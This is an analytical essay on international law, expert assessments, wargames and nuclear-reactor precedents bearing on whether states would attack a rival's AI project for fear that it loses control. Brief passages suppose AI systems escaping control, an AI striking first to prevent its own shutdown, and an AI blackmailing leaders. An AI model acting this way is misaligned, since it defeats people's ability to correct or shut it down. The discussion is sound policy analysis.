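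The computers also have to be destructible in case the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses "dry tinder" to mean anything that would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The added danger matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99 per cent likely anyway, but it could make things much worse if the risk would otherwise have been 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent, according to a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*. On that estimate, much of the case for Plan A depends on the switches working.

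Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that they would be ready. The scenario moves from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, but by the project's own assessment, work on several essential parts has not started. He adds that the two countries would still have to agree on whose evidence counts and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. In a reply to the LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's defenders admit that beyond open research and destructible computers, governments would "muddle through" case by case. They think this would still be much better than the present situation. But that leaves open who would decide that the deal has broken down, and a mistaken decision could lead to the destruction of most of the world's newest computers.

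### Why an expected accident is not an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, except in self-defence or in military measures endorsed by the Security Council (Carayannis and Draper, 2022). Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this wording requires a state that fears a rival's AI to wait until an attack begins.

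Some states and lawyers allow a little more, relying on the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers who accept this standard would let a state strike first when an attack is about to begin and nothing else can stop it.

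The Caroline standard lets a state use force before an attack happens, but it still requires that an attack be coming, and B plans none. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because the United States had not shown that Iran had aimed the mines in question at American ships. Lawyers dispute whether this makes hostile intent a general requirement. If it does, A's legal case would fail because A trusts B's intentions.

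Recent scholarship on AI and the use of force focuses more on causation than on intent. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, also examines whether the ban on force requires causation and by what standard. If B's system escaped and damaged A's power grid, the harm would not have happened without B's launch, but whether it was foreseeable would depend on B's test records. This analysis could help A hold B responsible after an accident, but it would not give A a right to attack beforehand.

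A would have a better claim to self-defence if the escaped system were already attacking it from B's servers. The United States and some other governments say that a state may use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group from attacking from its territory. A could try to extend this argument to an AI that B cannot stop. Many governments reject the doctrine even for armed groups, however, and A would be acting too late to prevent the loss of control.

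Scher and colleagues nevertheless base protective action on Article 51, arguing that the danger is so large and fast that self-defence may require acting first. Webster's test concerned an imminent attack, but their MIRI draft requires only that somebody "imminently intends to conduct" forbidden development, which might be years away from producing anything dangerous. The Security Council rejected a similar claim in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel had called self-defence. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that a state with good evidence for preventive military action should take that evidence to the Council.

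A could reply that its survival is at stake. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was in question. But the court left that question open only for self-defence. It also said that threatening force is illegal if using it would be, which is a problem for the parts of MAIM that threaten physical attacks.

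### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity fits A's situation better, because it covers dangers that nobody intends and does not require B to have done anything wrong. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea if it helped to create the danger.

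The Commission gives an example of a government using bombs to contain an accident. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground outside British territorial waters and began spilling oil. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and nobody seems to have protested. An attack on B's data centre would be different, though A would like to present it in the same way. The tanker was already leaking, its owners had no further use for it, and it was not on another country's soil.

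The International Court of Justice took a stricter view of future dangers in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case (1997). Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, citing risks to drinking water and wildlife. The judges accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable. They rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. A 30 per cent chance of an accident would fail that test, however terrible the accident. The Commission is somewhat more lenient, allowing for some uncertainty if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A would not easily meet even that standard, because experts disagree so much about loss of control.

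A would also have trouble meeting the other conditions. Sabotage is not the only way to protect A if A could instead help B make its system safe. If A is racing to build a similar system, B can argue that A helped create the danger. The Commission also does not allow necessity to excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, and it counts the ban on aggression as one of them, so necessity almost certainly could not excuse bombing.

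The plea could still matter for milder measures, such as breaking a trade treaty to cut off B's supply of chips, or a cyber operation that stops a training run without damaging anything. Even if the plea succeeds, A might still have to compensate B for its losses, which could be considerable for a large training run.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law also places duties on B. For years, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal imposed controls on the smelter, which continued to operate.

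The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm apply the same idea to harm that has not happened yet. They expressly cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so they could apply even if there is only a small chance that B will lose control of its AI. B would have to assess the risk, notify A, and consult A about precautions. If they could not settle a dispute within six months, either could demand an impartial fact-finding commission, which might help governments that disagree about the danger.

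These articles are not a treaty, and they have gaps that matter for AI. They cover harm through physical consequences, which fits a polluted river better than software that copies itself into foreign computers. B may withhold information that is vital to its national security or protects industrial secrets, and would probably claim this about its most advanced models. If the talks fail, B must take A's interests into account but can still go ahead. If B neglected its duties, A could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending obligations it owes to B, but countermeasures may not involve force.

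### Authorisation and advance consent

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise force once it has identified a threat to the peace, even if no armed attack has occurred and nobody caused the threat on purpose. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, although it did not authorise force. It could reach the same conclusion about an AI project that was likely to escape control.

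Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a decision to authorise force. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could not authorise force against either of them. It might authorise force against a third country if both wanted to stop that country and Russia, Britain and France did not object. The MIRI draft is designed for a coalition in which the United States and China agree, and its members could seek this authorisation before attacking an outsider. However, under the draft they need only appeal to the Council and may act without its approval.

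Members of an agreement could also consent to enforcement in advance. The African Union's members did so in its founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member's territory in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such consent is still valid if that member's government later objects. Consent cannot bind a country that never gave it, and it is doubtful whether a country that has left the agreement is still bound. Scher and colleagues would keep former members subject to protective action, and they point out that the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea after it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under powers that do not depend on membership of that treaty.

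Plan A's switches would be easier to justify. If the United States agreed to let China shut down certain American data centres when the deal collapsed, China could do so remotely without attacking anyone. Destroying data centres in Mongolia would require Mongolia's consent too, since the attack would take place on its territory. Neither arrangement would cover a data centre that its owner had never declared, so China would again need Security Council authorisation or a claim of self-defence to destroy one.

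## Expert assessments, exercises and simulations of preventive attack

International law forbids most of the attacks that these proposals would permit, but a government that feared for its survival might ignore the law. Several political scientists and defence analysts have tried to judge how likely a preventive attack on an AI project is. Most of them consider a rival that becomes too strong, so their conclusions need adapting to the case where state A fears that B will lose control of its system.

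### When leaders might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what governments would do if AGI seemed close, leaving aside the technical question of how it might work. They apply a framework of four variables to three scenarios for preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from getting one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

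Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the likelihood of a preventive attack depends on the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well each preventive strategy would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, countries that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

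Even if the probability of war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in 15 years would be about 14 per cent. A low probability of war also doesn't rule out attacks that don't lead to war. Delaney's estimates for sabotage imply a 42 per cent chance that China will come to expect American superintelligence to disempower it and will then delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney, Burdette and Demelash could all be right if the sabotage stayed covert, or if the United States chose not to answer it with force.

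Burdette reached a similar conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article written with Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. RAND's summary lists preventive war among the six ways. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of RAND researchers wrote much of the literature. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM and, with David Frelinger, the strategy of riding out the arrival of AGI.

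### Adapting the framework to accidents

Burdette and Demelash expect preventive attacks mainly when a power shift would leave a state "vulnerable to predation by a hostile rival". A's fear that B will lose control of its AI doesn't fit that description, because B is not hostile. None of their four variables covers loss of control, but each has a counterpart for a state that fears an accident.

| Variable | If A fears B's power | If A fears an accident |
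|---|---|---|
| Expected change | How much stronger B will become, how fast and for how long | How likely B is to lose control, how far the harm would spread and whether anyone could undo it |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Whether it keeps B from getting ahead | Whether it makes an accident less likely, in B or anywhere else |
| Cost of an attack | Retaliation, escalation and lost trade | The same, plus the loss of any chance to work with B's engineers on safety |
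| Inevitability of conflict | Whether B will attack or make demands once it is strong | Whether B will go ahead despite warnings and offers of help |

The adaptation changes some of the conclusions. Slow adoption of AI would reassure a state that fears its rival's power, because the rival would need years to turn a capable system into factories and weapons. It would do less to reassure a state that fears an accident, because the rival's engineers could lose control of a system in the laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

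The last variable may be easier for A to judge when it fears an accident than when it fears that a stronger B would turn on it. A can watch whether B takes reckless risks today, but has to guess what B's leaders will want years from now. If B postpones a launch after a bad test, or lets foreign experts examine its safeguards, A has some evidence that it can achieve its aim without force.

Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks harder by building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that no single site is vital. This, like a similar proposal by Mazarr, would also make it harder for B's own operators to shut everything down.

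### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

A state with a monopoly on AGI would plausibly be the more likely attacker, because it would have stronger forces and would know from experience what the technology can do. A state that is still behind has to rely on forecasts. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is.

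"Relatively more likely" may still mean unlikely. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it.

If the motive is fear of an accident, the order could be reversed, depending on whether later developers learn from the first. Suppose the first country to build the system has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of it, and four later developers, which copy its safety methods, have a 5 per cent chance each. If their risks are independent, the later developers together add a 19 per cent chance of an accident. Most of the danger then comes before anyone has a monopoly, so a state that fears an accident has most reason to act during that period. But if nobody learns from the first country and each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the risk from the four later developers together is 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent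 from the first. A country that had safely built the first system would then have good reason to worry about the others.

That country would also struggle to persuade anyone that safety was its real concern, because stopping the imitators would preserve its monopoly. If it refused to show them how it kept its own system under control, they could reasonably conclude that it cared more about its lead than about safety.

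### What nuclear weapons deter

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays with differing views on how dangerous a race to AGI would be. RAND commissioned them with Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, Fearon argues that AGI would not let any country conquer a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal.

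To do that, the attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, or build a nearly perfect defence against whatever was left. Nobody could test such an operation in advance, and thousands of things would have to go right. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities beforehand. Even enormous economic growth would not help the attacker much. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that neither a sudden superweapon nor an AI-driven shift in global power is likely enough to justify preemptive attacks.

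Fearon takes these two dangers from a list of five by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND. The fourth item is artificial entities that threaten global security on their own account, and Fearon writes that he has no considered views on it. His argument therefore weakens the power-shift motive between nuclear powers but not the loss-of-control motive. A nuclear arsenal deters a government by threatening cities that the government wants to keep. A's arsenal would not deter an AI system that has escaped from B, and A would gain nothing by destroying B's cities in retaliation.

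If Fearon is right about conquest, fear of an accident could be one of the better reasons for the United States or China to attack the other's AI project. This is less certain for countries without nuclear weapons, which would still have ordinary reasons to fear a neighbour with AGI.

Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Anyone who assumed this, he writes, would have to conclude that the only rational course was to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to look for limits on what AGI could do. Yudkowsky comes close to accepting the conclusion, since he wants governments to be ready to bomb forbidden data centres.

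Some of the limits Fearon finds are practical. An AI could not predict the outcome of complex events from information it doesn't have, and people would still have to build the factories and reorganise the armies that its ideas required. These obstacles would also hinder an escaped system, but they are more reassuring about conquest than about accidents, because disarming a nuclear power takes near-perfection and shutting down hospitals or a power grid does not. Fearon also considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and says he is not sure what anyone could do about it. Rendall and colleagues add that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, giving the example of viruses, which people could hardly have imagined before modern medicine.

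Fearon compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can prevail even if its army is weaker. By this logic, A has reason to bid high if it thinks that B's project might kill everyone. B has less reason to bid high for the project, because it could get most of the same benefits later by a safer route. But B would also be defending its territory against attack, and it might care more about that than about any data centre.

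### Reasons to expect an attack, and reasons for doubt

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is much more worried than Fearon. In his essay for the same volume, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks a state might strike on incomplete information if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

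Fearon and Brundage disagree less than they seem to, because even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, a leader might act on a mistaken fear of the kind Brundage describes. But the war Brundage describes is about power, and he treats loss of control as a separate kind of crisis.

He comes closest to connecting the two subjects when he discusses enforcement. He wants countries to agree on safety and security standards, verify that everyone follows them, and penalise those who don't. The penalties start with chip restrictions, remote switch-offs and trade sanctions. In extreme cases, where an AI system poses a clear and imminent threat to international security, he would allow a coalition to threaten military action. One of his examples is a country that removes human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research.

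This proposal would let A threaten B over the danger of an accident even if B meant no harm. As under the MIRI draft agreement, A would have to prove only that B broke a rule. Brundage distinguishes the proposal from the preemptive war he warns against because the coalition would be enforcing well-defined standards, but he concedes that the difference between the two kinds of attack may look small.

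Brundage also gives reasons why A might expect carelessness. In 2025, the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures may explain part of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies still released products with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

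Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. Their doubts about a preventive war arise partly because the two leading countries have nuclear weapons and partly because a rival's programme would be difficult to eliminate. Iran physically attacked data centres that Amazon runs in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States, but neither host country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

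By contrast, Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In such a war, it might never become clear whether a government had bombed a particular data centre to weaken its enemy, win the AI race, prevent an accident, or do all three.

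They discuss wars that arise from fear of a rival's advantage, and treat loss of control as another danger of the same race. They also describe a conflict that begins with the fear of losing control, but it is between people and an AI system. People might want to shut the system down before it became too powerful, and the system might act first to prevent that. If this happened during a crisis between A and B, B's system could be hardest to control just as A prepared to attack B's data centres.

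### What leaders believe

Mueller points out in his essay for the volume that whether A attacks depends on what its leaders believe about AI, and that they may be wrong. He describes three ways to avert an attack. A government can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by being transparent or sharing technology.

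Threats of retaliation work less well against a state that fears an accident with its rival's AI. Suppose state A thinks B's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident in which A would lose 100. If A has no share in B's gains and an attack would stop B for good, B has to make A expect losses of at least 30 from attacking. If A thought it would lose 1,000 in an accident, that minimum would be 300. Mueller also notes that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations can be hard to trace. If B had only a 40 per cent chance of identifying A as the attacker, it would have to threaten two and a half times as much, or 750 in the second case. A government that expected extinction might be impossible to deter.

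Reassurance is more promising, as long as B offers evidence that it can control the system and not just a share of the benefits.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Helping leaders understand how powerful AI could be may make them more willing to attack a rival that is about to build it, but keeping them uninformed seems plainly wrong. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but are also less likely to start a preventive war.

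This dilemma combines two beliefs, that AI will be enormously powerful and that nobody yet knows how to control it, but a leader may hold the first without the second. The first alone is a reason to race, and perhaps to stop a rival from winning. The second makes winning less attractive, so if both governments hold it, each has a reason to slow down. If only A's government holds it, A may feel that it has to stop B. Advisers who stress the power of AI and leave out the difficulty of controlling it may therefore do more harm than those who explain both.

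The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that moving quickly and openly could be safer, because governments would share an understanding of what the technology can do. She suggests they could track computing power, inspect hardware, measure electricity use, and agree on how to respond when a system makes a mistake.

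A faster race could settle arguments about how powerful the new systems are, since everyone would soon see what they could do. But it would be a dangerous way to settle arguments about whether they can be controlled, because the decisive evidence might be an accident, and there would be less time for tests that could provide safer evidence. Kreps's case for speed is therefore stronger if one expects governments to miscalculate than if one expects engineers to fail to control the systems.

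### What exercises have tested

Exercises and games let researchers watch people make decisions that no government has yet faced. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants had to respond to an attack by a rogue AI, and the main difficulty was working out who or what was responsible.

An invented example shows how hard this can be even with good evidence. Suppose somebody has attacked A's power grid. A's analysts initially put the chance that B ordered the attack at 80 per cent, that criminals did it at 15 per cent, and that an escaped AI did it at 5 per cent. They then learn that the attack also damaged B's own networks, which they would expect in 80 per cent of escapes, 20 per cent of criminal attacks and 10 per cent of deliberate attacks by B. The chance that an AI escaped rises to about 27 per cent, but deliberate attack is still the most likely explanation, at 53 per cent. If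 A retaliates, it may well be attacking the government whose engineers know most about the AI and could help to stop it.

The exercise begins after people have lost control, whereas a preventive attack would come before, but its result still matters for the decision to attack. A government that expects to recognise an escaped AI quickly can wait to respond until an escape happens, while one that expects weeks of confusion has more reason to act beforehand or to invest in better ways of tracing attacks.

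RAND's Breakwater simulation, from April 2026, deals with rivalry between the United States and China. That is closer to the situation in which a preventive attack might occur, but rivalry also gives players a reason to attack that is unrelated to accidents. If the American team in such a game wrecked a Chinese data centre, an observer could not tell from the move alone whether the players feared Chinese power or a Chinese accident. There seems to be no published record of a game in which a player attacked a rival's AI project for fear that the rival would lose control of it.

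Researchers could design a game to separate fear of a rival's power from fear that it will lose control of its AI. In one version, the other side's new system would make it much stronger and would be easy to control. In another, the other side would be a close ally that had already shared its gains, but its engineers would be struggling to control the system. Other versions would include both dangers or neither. Players would write down their reasons before they moved so that they could not change them later to suit the outcome. If players attacked the ally, that would be evidence that fear of an accident alone can lead people to choose force.

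Such a study would need many games. If players attacked in one game in five on average, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of seeing no attack in ten games. To show reliably that players attack in 40 per cent of games in one version and 20 per cent in another, the researchers would need to run about 80 games of each. Officials rarely have time for more than a few, and students or volunteers might decide differently.

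The scenario's author also settles much of what real governments would argue about. If the briefing states that B's system has a 30 per cent chance of escaping, the players don't have to decide whether to trust the intelligence or whose experts to believe. A more realistic game would give the two teams different evidence and let them dispute the number. Even then, the players would know that nobody could die. Some might attack to make the game more interesting, and others might hold back to avoid looking reckless in front of colleagues.

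Invented scenarios are a poor way to estimate how often states would attack. They are better at exposing practical gaps, such as a hotline that nobody is authorised to use or a shutdown plan that depends on the network under attack. They can also reveal what information players want before deciding, for example whether teams consistently ask to see the rival's test results before choosing between help and sabotage.

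Surveys have mostly asked experts about the technology. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave AI, on average, a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Burdette and Demelash expect the danger of preventive attack to be greatest when leaders hold such beliefs, but the survey covered AI experts, who don't decide whether to go to war. No published survey seems to have asked officials or the public whether they would support attacking a foreign AI project to prevent an accident. Their answers might depend heavily on whether they were told that the other country could retaliate.

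## How states responded to unsafe foreign nuclear reactors

Governments have already had to deal with dangerous technology in other countries. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in an accident that spread radioactive contamination across large parts of Europe. Other countries had reactors that might also fail. Much like a state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, their neighbours worried more about the owner's competence than its intentions.

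### Paying for repairs after Chernobyl

The United States and the Soviet Union began working together on reactor safety while they were still rivals. An American team toured Soviet plants in March 1987, and a year later the two governments set up a joint committee of experts to share safety information. *Melting Ice*, an article from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an uneasy relationship that both sides entered with trepidation.

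Foreign inspectors saw much more after communist rule collapsed. According to Van Oudenaren's *The Limits of Conditionality* (2001), Western experts considered two Soviet designs especially dangerous. The RBMK, the Chernobyl type, had a basic flaw that engineers could reduce but not eliminate. The VVER-440/230 lacked safety features common in the West, and its pressure vessel became brittle with age. When the Soviet Union broke up, 26 reactors of these designs were running: 15 in Russia, four in Bulgaria, three in Ukraine, two in Lithuania and two in what is now Slovakia.

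In July 1992, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, announced a programme to make Soviet-designed nuclear plants safer. G7's *Economic Declaration* (1992) expressed "great concern" about the plants but affirmed that each state was responsible for the safety of its own. It offered help and made no threats. G7's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) also recognised that all states had a legitimate concern in the safe management of nuclear power everywhere. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries adopted in 1994, addresses this concern mildly, by having members report on their own plants and review each other's reports.

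The G7 governments found it harder to agree on who should pay. German chancellor Helmut Kohl and French president François Mitterrand discussed American and Japanese reluctance to join a common fund at the 1992 summit. In the German record, *The Chancellor's Meeting with French President Mitterrand* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1992), Mitterrand calls this reluctance foolish because an exploding plant would be "the drama of the century". He also remarks that the plants are a long way from Japan and the United States. Kohl replies that Americans would feel the effects of an accident in Bulgaria or Ukraine too.

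The fund, called the Nuclear Safety Account, opened in 1993. TIME's *Money for Red Nukes* reported that it was supposed to reach $700 million but would start with $75 million. Germany and France, the G7 members most exposed to fallout from Eastern Europe, were to provide all but $14 million of the initial sum. The *Nuclear Safety Account* page of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which manages the fund, puts total contributions at over €440 million by the end of 2023.

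The earlier model, with its made-up payoffs, shows why one frightened country may be unable to pay another enough to stop. Suppose the accident risk is 0.3, A has no share in B's gains, and A does not consider attacking. A would pay up to 30 to stop B, but B expects 40 from going ahead. Three countries as exposed as A could together offer up to 90, but each would prefer the other two to pay.

### Promises to close reactors

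Donors wanted the reactors repaired first and closed later. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (1994) made all aid to the most dangerous plants conditional on a plan to shut them down early. But the US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Nuclear Safety* (1996) found that none of the highest-risk reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one. The owners had no money for replacement power plants and worried about what would happen to the workers. By 2000, donors had contributed about $1.9 billion to improve the safety of Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000).

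Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant shows how safety aid can backfire. In 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Bulgarian government that it was imprudent to keep running the older reactors in the conditions they had seen. Two years later, Bulgaria accepted 24 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) from the Nuclear Safety Account for urgent repairs. In return, it promised to close units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998.

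The whole repair programme cost about 125 million ecus, of which the Bulgarian operator paid nearly 58 million. Van Oudenaren reports that the operator became increasingly reluctant to write off this investment by closing the plant four years later. A new government took office, and by mid-1995 officials were claiming that the reactors could run for many more years. One Bulgarian commentator called the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism". In October 1995, G7 ambassadors asked Bulgaria not to restart unit 1 without further tests. The Bulgarians replied that their own institutes and the Russian designer had already tested its pressure vessel thoroughly.

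A could have the same trouble if it helped B make its AI safer. The help might lower the risk of an accident but also strengthen B's wish to continue. The commitment problem also takes an unusual form, because B receives the help before it has to give up the technology.

Russia accepted similar conditions in 1993 and soon broke them. Van Oudenaren explains that the donors had little leverage because they offered far less aid than Russia needed, and that the two sides had very different views of Russia's nuclear future. Russia kept all 15 of its high-risk reactors running into the 2010s.

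Ukraine drove a harder bargain over Chernobyl, where other reactors had kept running after the explosion. *Ukraine drops its price to shut Chernobyl* (Reeves, 1995) reported that Ukraine at first demanded $4 billion to close the plant. It settled for $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion more, mainly in loans, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 pressure ends in deal to close Chernobyl*. The Ukrainian environment minister complained that the West had used economic pressure to get his government to sign. The last reactor stopped in December 2000.

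Besides offering money, the European Union (EU) required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close eight reactors as a condition of joining (European Court of Auditors, 2016). Nuclear Engineering International's *European report criticises progress in decommissioning Soviet era reactors* gives the closure dates. Bulgaria closed Kozloduy's units 1 and 2 in 2002, five years later than it had promised in 1993, and units 3 and 4 in 2006, eight years later than promised. Lithuania closed the first reactor at its Ignalina plant in 2004 and the second in 2009. Slovakia closed one reactor at Bohunice in 2006 and the other about two years later.

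Lithuania and Slovakia joined the EU in May 2004, before closing any of the four reactors they had agreed to shut down in return for membership. They still kept their promises, probably because their accession treaty included the closures and the EU they now belonged to had courts and a common budget. This solves the commitment problem, but it requires an institution that both sides accept, and the United States and China have nothing comparable.

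The compensation was large. An audit covering the years to 2010 found that the EU had committed €2.85 billion, or about €356 million per reactor (Elektor, *Auditors criticise decommissioning of nuclear reactors in Eastern Europe*). In 2016, the auditors estimated that dismantling the eight reactors would cost at least €5.7 billion, and perhaps twice that including disposal of the most radioactive waste (World Nuclear News, *Funding gaps remain in decommissioning of East European reactors*). They also found that the EU's payments gave the three countries poor incentives to finish the work on time and at reasonable cost. In June 2026, Lithuania was still preparing to dismantle Ignalina's reactor cores, and nobody had yet dismantled the core of a Chernobyl-type reactor (Jokūbaitis, 2026, *Lithuania gears up to dismantle Chornobyl-type reactors*).

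### Temelín and Barsebäck

Austria had similar leverage over the Czech Republic, which wanted to join the EU and was about to open a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border. The Christian Science Monitor's *European neighbors see red over nuclear plant* reports that Austrian protesters blocked border crossings for two months while their government threatened to veto Czech membership.

The Austrian and Czech governments met in Melk, Austria, in December 2000, with the EU as mediator. The Czechs agreed to new safety and environmental studies before commercial operation and to an early-warning system, according to RFE/RL (2000), and the agreement called for an end to the blockades. The experts who then reviewed the Temelin plant did not agree on everything, but a European Commission report concluded that the process had narrowed the gaps in understanding on ten major issues. In November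 2001, Austria stopped blocking the energy part of the Czech EU membership talks in return for Czech acceptance of seven safety demands, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *At last an agreement on Temelin*.

Austria wanted the Temelín agreement included in the Czech accession treaty to make it enforceable before the European Court. Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reports that Britain, Sweden and Finland, which had nuclear plants, prevented this. When a joint parliamentary commission finished its work in 2008, the two sides still disagreed about the legal status of their agreements, according to the Czech government's *Parliamentary commission Temelin declares its mission completed*. Temelín kept running. Western governments thought its newer type of reactor was worth upgrading, so Austria could not get the united support that had helped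 to close Ignalina.

Denmark got more of what it wanted from Sweden, though not necessarily through its own efforts. It had campaigned since 1987 for the closure of Sweden's Barsebäck plant, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, but Environment Daily notes that Swedes had already voted in a 1980 referendum to replace nuclear power by 2010. Danish pressure may have influenced which plant closed first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Sweden's industry minister, after meeting his Danish counterpart, confirmed that Barsebäck's second reactor would close, but warned that he would not leave Swedes without electricity on a cold winter's day.

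The two Barsebäck reactors closed in 1999 and 2005. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*, the plant's owner, Sydkraft, challenged the closure decision legally and negotiated for replacement generating capacity as well as money. The Swedish state and the companies settled the costs among themselves. Cision's *Barsebäck* reports that the state-owned company Vattenfall was to receive about 5.7 billion kronor in total for supplying Sydkraft with replacement power and a share in another plant. NS Energy reported that closing the second reactor cost the state a net 3.2 billion kronor. These costs were high for one power plant, even though the two countries involved were on excellent terms.

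### Lithuania's boycott of Astravets

Lithuania, which had closed Ignalina under pressure from others, soon became worried about a neighbour's reactors. The Russian state company Rosatom built a plant for Belarus at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. Relations between Lithuania and Belarus are the most hostile in any of these European disputes. The reactors have a modern Russian design, but Lithuania objected to their location. *Lithuania considers banning purchases of electricity from Belarus’ nuclear power plant* (bne IntelliNews, 2019) reports that Lithuania also complained of secrecy and a breach of the Espoo Convention, a treaty on assessing environmental effects across borders.

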